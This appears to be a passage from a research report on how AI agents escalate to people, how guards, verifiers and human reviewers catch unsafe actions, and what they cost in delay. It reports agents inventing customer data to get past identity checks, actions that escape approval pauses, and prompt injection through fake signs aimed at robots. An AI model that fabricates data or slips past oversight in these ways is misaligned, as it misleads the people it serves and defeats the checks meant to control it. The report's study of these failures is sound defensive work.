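Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got its own location wrong. Together, these errors led it to keep going instead of making an emergency stop.

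Exponent's findings are part of a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that the report contains almost nothing about General Motors' role. This is a bigger concern for the report's account of what the companies knew and disclosed than for the technical findings, in which Exponent blames Cruise's own software. Koopman (2024) also analysed the crash but relied mainly on the same two documents, so his paper isn't an independent check of the facts.

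In this case the car was already in a better position than the one it was trying to reach. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but moving to the kerb endangered the woman under the car. The car also chose between staying put and pulling over based on incorrect information about the collision. A fallback offers little protection if it depends on the same mistaken information as the decision it is supposed to correct.

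The thresholds from earlier sections show how low the risk should have been before the car moved. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives. The car should then move only if the chance that somebody is under it or in its path is below 1 in 10,000. A car that can't locate what it just hit can't support such a low estimate. A simpler rule, which doesn't require the software to classify the collision correctly, would keep the car stationary after any collision until a person has checked. But stationary cars can also do harm, as when stalled robotaxis blocked traffic during a later blackout in San Francisco.

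Some early accounts also left out what happened after the stop. Fortune reported that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed in a meeting that the car had then moved forward and dragged her. Operators should therefore log everything a system does after it enters its supposed safe state.

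### Stopping halfway through a software task

A software agent can also cause harm by stopping partway through a task. Databases avoid this by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. But an agent often works across several systems, and no single transaction covers them all.

Suppose an agent moves a team's branches to a new server. It copies the branches, changes each colleague's settings to use the new server, and then deletes the old copies. If a guard blocks it after the copying, nothing is lost. If the guard blocks it halfway through changing the settings, some colleagues will save their work on one server and some on the other, and the two sets of branches will differ more the longer the agent waits. Changing the remaining settings or changing the first half back would be safer than stopping. Engineers call an action that reverses an earlier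 step a compensating action, and a fail-closed guard may block that as well.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a guard wrongly blocks 3% of harmless actions, each independently, and a task needs ten actions, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The first wrong block falls on the first action in only 3% of tasks. In another 23%, the agent has already changed something when the guard stops it.

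An operator can reduce this risk by having the guard check the whole plan before the agent starts. The agent should do the irreversible steps last, and the guard should allow the compensating actions for every step it has approved. The advance check doesn't help if a problem emerges only during the work, so the operator also has to decide where the agent may stop.

### Blocked agents and the "verifier tax"

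Even if a block does no direct harm, the agent may respond to it badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes and call it the verifier tax. They give the evidence their lowest rating for certainty because it comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

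That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent must follow written policies and has tools that change a database. It succeeds if the database is correct at the end. The researchers also checked each run for three kinds of violation: changing something before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit agreement, and using made-up data such as an invented customer number.

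They tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 tasks. In one design, the agent acted without any check. In the other two designs, the same model also planned each step and verified each action before it ran, either with general rules alone or with the company's policy as well. After a rejection, the agent could revise its action. If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the system ran the last one anyway. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the share completed without any violation in brackets.

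| Model and tasks | No verifier | General rules | Company's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

These results don't support the survey's explanation very well. The agents almost never finished a task safely even when nothing was blocking them, so the verifier can't have caused the low rate of safe completion. It slightly raised that rate for GLM-4-9B and made little difference to the total number of tasks completed. Its clearest drawback was the extra computation, since runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

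Sah and colleagues stress that agents rarely recovered from a block, but the agents also failed most tasks when nothing was blocked. In runs with a verifier, they completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong, 18.7% when the verifier rejected something but the tools gave no errors, 13.1% when there were only tool errors, and 7.7% when there were both. The rule that let a third attempt through had little effect, because only 28 runs reached it and only one of those succeeded.

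The verifier also seems to have missed the most common violation. In the shop tasks, it reportedly caught 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals, yet the study's breakdown lists made-up data in 93.7% of that model's runs. The 93.7% figure weights the three designs equally, so at least 90% of the runs with a verifier must have contained made-up data. The verifier probably missed it because it only read text and couldn't reliably tell where a customer number had come from.

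In one case, an agent without a verifier did get around an obstacle unsafely. The customer was reluctant to share identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details and gave the agent access to an account. The benchmark counted the run as a success because the final database was correct. The section on AI reviewers discusses whether agents also retry after a guard denies an action.

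### When blocking helps an agent finish

Sah and colleagues suggest having ordinary code check that every identifier came from earlier in the session. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested similar checks on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Their checks, or gates, are short programs that look up the relevant records before an action runs. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible. The others check baggage changes, block changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before altering it.

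With four gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. For GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

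Most of the improvement came from tasks where a gate blocked something. In those 26 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, which accounts for 25 of the 31 additional successes. In the other 24 tasks, the rise from 46.7% to 51.7% could be due to chance.

The gates helped because the airline's tools would carry out a forbidden cancellation without returning an error, so nothing alerted the agent that the database was now wrong and the task had failed. A gate blocked the cancellation while the agent could still do something else. In one task, the customer lied to get a cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while those without it succeeded in at most one of 16, because the gate checked the booking record and did not rely on what the customer said.

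Blocking a forbidden action can raise or lower an agent's success rate. Suppose the agent proposes such an action in a share f of its runs. Let u be its chance of completing the task if the action runs, and r its chance if a guard blocks it. Blocking then changes the success rate by f(r − u). A forbidden cancellation spoils the task, so u is close to 0 and any recovery is a gain. An agent that invents a customer name may still leave the database correct, so u can be high. If u is greater than r, blocking lowers the success rate even though the block is right, and the operator should look at safe completions instead of total completions.

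A gate also adds nothing if the tool already enforces the rule. In τ²-bench's shop tasks, where the tools do this, successes went from 40 to 37 out of 64 with gates added. The difference could be chance, but Reddy and colleagues found that a bug in one gate blocked corrected attempts the tool would have accepted. And a gate can't make an agent recover after being blocked. In one airline task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five times.

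The researchers based the gates on the airline's policy and tested them on the tasks they had been studying, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. The method also works only for rules that a program can check against records. A program can check whether a ticket is refundable, but not what a user means by "old branches". An operator can use gates for the clear rules, leaving fewer cases for a model or a person to judge.

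### Authorising emergency actions in advance

Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, so if a gate crashes, the action runs. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, blocks the action if its checking program crashes. An operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and an expiry time. The program checks every proposed action against the mission, and an independent gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if both accept. An expired mission or a missing detail also leads to a block.

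For example, a hospital robot may have a mission to take medicine to Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The robot's language model may treat the notice as true, but the robot can't deliver to Station 103 until an operator signs a new mission.

If the checking program fails, however, a robot whose every action is blocked can't get itself out of danger. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a small set of emergency actions in advance, each under its own narrow conditions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. The same approach would let a coding agent undo a half-finished change while its checking program is unavailable.

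They didn't test the emergency actions, but they did test the ordinary checks with 240 attacks on two language models, using false instructions from sources such as signs and audio. The models proposed an unauthorised action 109 times, and the program rejected every one. In a separate test, it accepted all seven legitimate actions, but with so few cases, the true rate of needless blocks could be as high as about 35%. None of the tests involved a physical robot or a full simulator.

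In one early test, the operator intended the robot to make an emergency return to base only if its battery was low, but the signed mission left out that condition, so the program accepted a return that it should have rejected. Once the researchers added the condition, the program rejected the same action. Attackers can exploit such gaps by faking emergencies to keep a robot stopped or send it home. Each emergency action therefore needs a condition that the robot can confirm with trusted sensors. Even then, the robot may pick the wrong authorised action. Cruise's car was designed both to stay still and to pull over, and it chose wrongly.

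### Why some needless refusals are unavoidable

Checks written as ordinary code can also be wrong. Reddy and colleagues audited five such gates and found that 63 of their 320 blocks stopped an action that was part of the correct solution. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, while the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Success fell when they removed the cancellation gate and rose by a few percentage points when they removed any one of the others. Guard models also make many such errors. In one test by Jing and colleagues, GPT-OSS Safeguard denied nearly a quarter of the permitted requests.

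For some policies, even the best-engineered guard will block some permitted outputs or pass some forbidden ones. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove this for guards that check a language model's output before anyone uses it. If the model can produce any finite text, an error-free guard exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given output breaks the policy.

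An algorithm can check text for a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it would ever delete a shared branch. Suppose a perfect guard could do this. For any program P, we could write a second program that simulates P without touching any branches, then deletes a shared branch if P finishes. The guard would block the second program exactly when P finishes. We could therefore use the guard to determine whether any given program will ever finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

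For an undecidable policy, a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. However, Amer and colleagues show that for any given pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes, although no single algorithm can construct such guards in general. The first result doesn't apply if the model's outputs have a maximum length, because a perfect guard then exists in principle, though it may be impractical to find or run.

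The proof assumes that somebody has defined exactly which outputs are forbidden. If the rule is unclear, people may disagree about whether a block was a mistake, so a guard can't be perfect until they settle what the rule means. Amer and colleagues also argue that blocking more doesn't necessarily make a system safer, because a guard may block a warning or a remedy. For instance, a guard that blocks every message containing a password could stop an agent from telling a colleague which password has leaked.

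An operator can sometimes check what a program does as it runs instead of predicting it from the text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban perfectly if the ban covers specific actions and the monitor can see and stop each one. For example, the monitor could let a script run but block any attempt to delete a shared branch. This doesn't work if the forbidden act is handing over a harmful text, because the monitor would first have to determine whether the text is harmful. Interrupting a script may also leave a task half finished, so the operator still has to provide a safe way to complete or undo it.

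## How does escalation work, and how well do people review?

When an agent escalates, the system has to pause at the right moment, hold the action, give a suitable person enough information to decide, and make sure the answer still applies when it arrives. The person then has to notice if the action is dangerous. In a 2026 experiment with 1,053 people, most did not notice when an action was dangerous.

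### One escalation from start to finish

Suppose the coding agent decides at 10:00 to delete six branches from the server and asks the user, who answers at 10:40. Agent systems differ in what triggers such a question. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person before at least some actions. Some ask before every action by default. Others ask only when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, when the estimated risk is high, or when the agent's confidence is low. Several let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and ask only when an action would cross the boundary.

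Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by their impact and whether they can be undone. It describes three tiers: actions that simply run, actions that run while the system notifies an operator, and actions that wait for approval. Listing the branches would belong in the first tier, archiving them perhaps in the second, and deleting them in the third.

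The system then pauses the deletion and saves the agent's state, so the agent can continue later even if the computer restarts. The saved state needs to include what the agent has already done. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, and found that some rerun the interrupted step from the beginning when the answer arrives. If the agent had emailed the team earlier in that step, it would email them again. Three of the frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of completed work.

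Next, the system shows the reviewer a request. Wang, Li and Tian found that most approval prompts show little more than the raw command, and some only ask whether to allow "this action". Other systems explain the risk, show the exact changes to a file, or present a whole plan. AWS recommends describing the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. For the branches, a useful request would list all six with their owners and dates, quote the user's instruction, and state whether anyone could restore them, none of which would appear in a raw command that deletes every branch matching a pattern.

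The request also has to reach someone who can answer it, such as the colleague who owns the branch. If that person doesn't answer within a set time, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or using a safe default, such as leaving the branch alone.

A reviewer's simplest answer is yes or no. The most common design in the survey also lets the reviewer make the answer permanent, usually with a button labelled "always allow". This saves time but also approves actions that nobody has seen. Wang, Li and Tian point out that these permissions tend to accumulate, and that only two of the systems they surveyed offer a way to narrow them. A few systems let the reviewer edit the action or add a comment, so the user could approve four of the six branches and explain what is wrong with the other two.

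At 10:40, the user approves the deletion based on how the branches looked at 10:00. If a colleague added work to one of them at 10:20, the approval is out of date. The agent should record the latest change on each branch when it asks, compare that record with the server just before deleting, and ask again about any branch that has changed. It should carry out the approved action only once, and the system should log who approved it, when and why.

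### Actions that run during the pause

Pausing one action may not stop the others. Suppose the agent proposes deleting the branches and, at the same time, emailing the team to say the branches are gone. The system pauses to ask about the deletion, but the email goes out. If the user then rejects the deletion, the team has already received a false message.

Khan, an independent researcher, tested five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action and found this flaw in all of them. Two of the five are versions of the same design in different programming languages. A sixth framework only lets people review actions afterwards, so it had no pause to test. In one framework, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one request for approval. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did. A faster reviewer would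 make no difference, because the parallel action finishes before the request reaches anyone.

The flaw matters only if a model proposes such actions together. Khan tested this with four models on three tasks he chose because they tended to cause the problem, with 300 runs per model. An action ran despite the pause in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model, or 215 of the 1,200 runs in total. GPT-4o gave similar results with two of the other frameworks. Whenever a model proposed the actions together, the second one ran before anybody could answer.

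That last result follows almost directly from the design of the test, as Khan acknowledges. The workflow put the approval request and the consequential action on parallel paths, so the test shows what happens when an operator expects one pause to stop the whole run. An operator who attaches a separate approval to every dangerous action should be better protected.

The problem also seems to be rare in ordinary work. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Sah and colleagues used, the models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. But GPT-4o proposed two changes at once in 9 of its 52 batches that included an action needing approval. On five tasks that each called for two consequential actions, such as publishing software and notifying people, it proposed both together in all 500 runs. Khan collected 13 public reports of related failures, but none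 confirms that an action ran while a person was deciding whether to allow it. GPT-4o is an old model, so an operator should measure how often its own agent proposes such changes together.

Khan's repair is a separate program outside the framework that every action must pass through just before it takes effect. It holds any action that needs approval until someone decides, and it blocks actions that a person has rejected, that have already run, or that come from a cancelled run. With it in place, no action escaped in any of the 1,200 runs, and each change took only about a millisecond longer. The repair works only if every action goes through the program and the operator has marked the right ones as needing approval. If nobody marked the email, it would still go out. Running actions one at a time would also solve the problem, but would slow down agents that do a lot of work in parallel.

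Cancelling a run can fail in a similar way. All six frameworks had configurations in which an action already under way took effect after the system reported the run as cancelled. A reviewer who rejects an action or cancels a run should therefore see a list of what the agent actually did.

### How often do people catch a dangerous command?

Even if the agent does pause for review, the reviewer may approve something dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared auto mode, the company's automated check, with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

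Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two figures in this table follow by subtraction:

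| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

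Testers also did worse as they saw more prompts, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Some of this decline may come from differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who click through prompts quickly may also see the most prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts.

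With more than a thousand testers, chance alone would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain how well the result applies elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users, although knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

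Data from real use suggest the same thing but are weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

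### What approval rates can show

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, but a high approval rate doesn't show that people are reviewing badly. Suppose one in 100 proposed actions is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the actions. A reviewer who approves every harmless action and catches only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would approve about 99.9%. The two approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, although the second reviewer misses most of the dangerous actions.

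An operator can measure this directly using the experiment's method. The system can occasionally show the reviewer a command the operator knows is dangerous, block it from running, and record the reviewer's answer. This gives a catch rate for the operator's own reviewers on the kinds of action they see.

Users behave differently with plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent asks them to approve. This suggests people pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, but it doesn't prove they are better at spotting danger. A user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design.

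Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (text commands that can do almost anything on a computer). As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow every shell command at 5%, and rules that allow anything run through a programming language such as Python at another 43%. The second kind is almost as broad, because a Python program can also delete files.

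Given these figures, an operator who adds prompts for minor actions can expect some users to switch off all prompts, including those for major actions. Anthropic's auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is running so that they can't bypass its check.

### What a weak reviewer's answer is worth

In the earlier example, where an action was worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, a perfect reviewer prevented an expected harm of 6. With a reviewer who approves every good action but catches only 13.6% of bad ones, the value of asking falls from 6 to about 0.8, before subtracting any loss from delay.

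| Reviewer | Bad actions caught | Value of asking | Chance that an approved action is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 6 | 0% |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 1.0 | 17.2% |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 0.8 | 17.8% |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.3 | 19.2% |

The last column shows that approval is weak evidence of safety. An action with a 20% chance of being bad before review still has an almost 18% chance after the average tester approves it. An agent that treats approval as proof of safety will be far too confident in its next step.

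A weak reviewer also changes what the agent should do with its most doubtful actions. If an action has only a 60% chance of being good, refusing is worth 0 and asking a perfect reviewer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking the average tester is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 30, or about −4.4, so the agent would do better to refuse. In this example, asking the average tester beats refusing only if the action has more than about a 72% chance of being good. If an operator sends every high-risk action to such a reviewer, many bad actions will run with a person's approval.

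Even when acting and refusing look equally good, which is when asking helps most, the average tester's answer is worth only about 1, compared with 7.5 for a perfect reviewer's. If the delay does more harm than the answer is worth, asking isn't worthwhile. These figures assume that the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment applies to the action being reviewed, so an operator should use its own catch rate instead.

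### What hospitals have learned about warnings

Hospitals have faced the same problem for much longer. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact dangerously, the software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites work by van der Sijs and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

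Researchers call the suspected cause alert fatigue. Another review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, explains it as a shift from deliberate judgement to habit when alerts are frequent. It describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and looked at a single point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

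But many overrides are correct. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. When pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Many of the alerts were false alarms, partly because the software ignored relevant facts about the patient. Almost half came from one combination of blood-thinning drugs.

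An older study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, found a larger share of mistakes. It examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode alerts most often, and found 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The software had already screened out many unimportant alerts, which may be one reason the share of mistakes was larger.

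Both studies show why counting overrides isn't enough. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends also tracking how often an alert calls for any action, how long people take to respond, why they override it, and what happens to patients. An operator of software agents could similarly ask reviewers for a short reason when they approve a high-risk action, and check a sample later.

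Making warnings harder to dismiss can also cause problems. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert that was almost impossible to override and led to clinically important delays in treatment.

### Asking fewer questions

The hospital evidence suggests removing questions that nobody needs to answer, and sandboxes are one way to do this. According to Wang, Li and Tian, Anthropic found that letting its coding agent work freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. A user who would have seen 50 prompts would then see about 8. If the decline in Anthropic's experiment comes from fatigue, that user's catch rate would stay closer to the early 17% than to the later 5%. But the sandbox has to be set up correctly, because nobody reviews what happens inside it.

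A system can also ask about a whole plan instead of each step, or ask only when it estimates that the risk is high. Wang, Li and Tian describe RTBAS, a research system that took the second approach and stopped every targeted attack in its tests while reducing the agent's usefulness by only 2%. None of the 21 deployed systems had adopted it by April 2026. "Always allow" also reduces prompts, but it removes future checks whether or not they would have been useful.

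Wang, Li and Tian argue that people are indispensable because only the user knows what they intended. This is a good reason to ask users what they want, such as which branches they meant, but a weaker reason to ask them whether a command is dangerous, since most of Anthropic's testers failed to recognise a dangerous command. Wang, Li and Tian also compare approval prompts with browser security warnings, which most people ignored until researchers made them simpler and less frequent.

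### A wrong answer about a school bus

A person can get even a simple factual question wrong. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a driverless Waymo car came upon such a bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus's red lights were flashing, its stop arms were extended, and children were getting on. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

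The car then sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB is still investigating the probable cause, and its report doesn't explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer, so the case isn't evidence of fatigue.

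The car was already in a safe state and left it because of one person's answer. The question also combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" didn't show which part the assistant doubted. Separate questions, with "I can't tell" as a possible answer, would have made a mistake easier to notice.

An agent can also treat an answer as evidence to combine with its own. Suppose a car is 95% sure that a bus's signals are active, and remote assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. If an assistant says "No", the odds that the signals are active fall from 19:1 to 19:99, a probability of about 16%. That is still far too high to drive past children, so the car should stay where it is and ask someone else or check its cameras again before moving.

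In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo notified regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. In November 2026, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The car in Austin had nobody on board, so it could have waited for the bus to leave without making a passenger late.

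## How much delay does each response add, and what happens when many agents ask at once?

Every check adds some delay, but few actions go through all of them. To find the average latency, an operator can add up the steps and count each one only for the actions that reach it:

average latency = t₁ + f × t₂ + e × (q + r)

The first check takes time t₁ for every action. It flags a share f of the actions for a second check, which takes time t₂. A share e of all actions goes to a person. Each of these waits in a queue for time q, and the person then takes time r to review it.

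Suppose 30 coding agents propose a total of 3,000 actions an hour. A rule check takes a millisecond and flags 10% of the actions for a guard model, which takes two seconds. The guard model sends 1% of all actions to a person, and the queue and review together take two minutes. The average delay per action is 0.001 + 0.2 + 1.2, or about 1.4 seconds. Human review, including the queue, accounts for 86% of that delay.

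The delay averages 1.4 seconds, but it is a millisecond for nine in ten actions, two seconds for most of the rest, and about two minutes for one in 100. A task with 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one two-minute wait. A guard twice as fast would reduce the average by only 0.1 seconds, while halving the share of actions that reach a person would reduce it by at least 0.6. The section on AI reviewers gives OpenAI's count of how many actions its own system escalates.

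### How long each step takes

Checks written as ordinary code are the fastest. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each action against a certificate listing the kinds of action and the records that the user's request covers. If an action falls outside the certificate, the gateway blocks it or asks the user to clarify. When no language model was involved, the gateway typically responded in about 0.2 milliseconds, of which the certificates accounted for less than 0.1.

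The delay was much longer when a language model wrote the certificate. The slowest 5% of certificates took more than 3.8 seconds with GPT-OSS-120B and more than 17.6 seconds with Llama-3.3-70B. In a fuller test, where the model also planned the action, Llama's slowest 5% took about 50 seconds or more. That figure seems to cover the whole trial, not just the check, because in another test, planning alone took over 35 seconds for the slowest 5% of Llama's plans. A certificate can cover several actions, so an agent doesn't face this delay at every step.

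The gateway also created work for people. None of the 108 trials of harmless tasks finished without a review. In 36 of them, the agent produced a draft that somebody still had to approve, and in the other 72 it didn't produce one. The measured delays don't include the wait for approval.

Two sources on driverless vehicles give network delays that can mislead in a similar way, because they don't include the time a person takes to look at the scene and decide what to do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects answers from seven US companies about the people who advise their vehicles remotely. The average one-way signal time ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with worst cases of 333 at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the company's network delay to the blink of an eye.

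Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave the senator no latency figure. It replied that a truck that gets no answer should still be safe because it can, for example, pull off the motorway. In the same set of replies, Waymo put the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", but did not give the worst case, which the senator had also asked for. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help.

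The table adds three measurements from earlier sections.

| Step | Typical time | Slow cases | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang's gateway, no language model | 0.2 ms | Slowest 1%: over 1.2–1.4 ms | A response from a server on the same machine |
| Khan's approval program | About 1 ms | – | Time added to each change |
| Llama Guard 3, tested by Chen and colleagues | 0.15 s | – | One step on one graphics processor |
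| Safety Sentry, tested by Chen and colleagues | 1.57 s | – | One step on one graphics processor |
| Zhu and Wang's certificates, written by a model | – | Slowest 5%: over 3.8–17.6 s | One certificate, with three different models |
| Zhu and Wang's full trials | – | Slowest 5%: over 10–50 s | Apparently the certificate, the plan and the check |
| Network link to a remote assistant | 0.1–0.3 s | Worst case: 0.33–0.5 s | A signal travelling one way |
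| Waymo's remote assistance | "A matter of seconds" | Not disclosed | From the car's request to the person's advice |

How long a user takes to approve a software action depends mostly on when they see the prompt. A user watching the screen might answer in ten seconds, while one at lunch might take an hour, so one team's average is a poor predictor of another's. An operator should record when each request appears, when somebody opens it and when they answer. Those times give the wait before the request is opened (q) and the time from opening to answer (r). More reviewers or better notifications will shorten q, and clearer requests will shorten r.

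### One reviewer and a queue

How long a request waits depends on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose one reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from request to answer is 60/(60 − λ) minutes, where λ is the number of requests per hour.

| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Average time to an answer | Slowest 5% take longer than | Average number of open requests |
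|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 3 hours | 59 |

Delays grow this fast because requests arrive at random times and sometimes bunch together, and a reviewer can't use quiet periods to answer requests that haven't arrived yet. At 59 requests an hour, the reviewer has only about one spare minute per hour to catch up.

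In the example with 30 coding agents, the guard escalated 1% of 3,000 actions an hour, or 30 requests. If a new rule raised that share to 1.8%, the reviewer would get 54 requests an hour. That 80% increase in requests would raise the average latency across all actions nearly eightfold, from 1.4 seconds to 11 seconds.

The model makes several assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
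- Review times vary at random around an average of one minute, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly one minute, the average at 54 requests an hour would be 5.5 minutes instead of 10.
- Agents keep sending requests at the same rate while they wait for answers. If each agent stopped work until it got a reply, 30 agents could never have 59 requests open.
- The reviewer answers requests in order and never takes a break.
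- The queue has been running long enough for the average to settle. At 59 requests an hour, that would take days of continuous work, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would have shorter delays.

If a second reviewer took requests from the same queue, the average time to an answer at 59 requests an hour would fall from 60 minutes to 1.3. Larger teams can also answer faster with the same workload per reviewer. A lone reviewer who gets 54 requests an hour is busy 90% of the time and takes an average of 10 minutes to answer. Ten reviewers who share 540 requests an hour are just as busy, but their average is 1.7 minutes.

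### When one cause affects every agent

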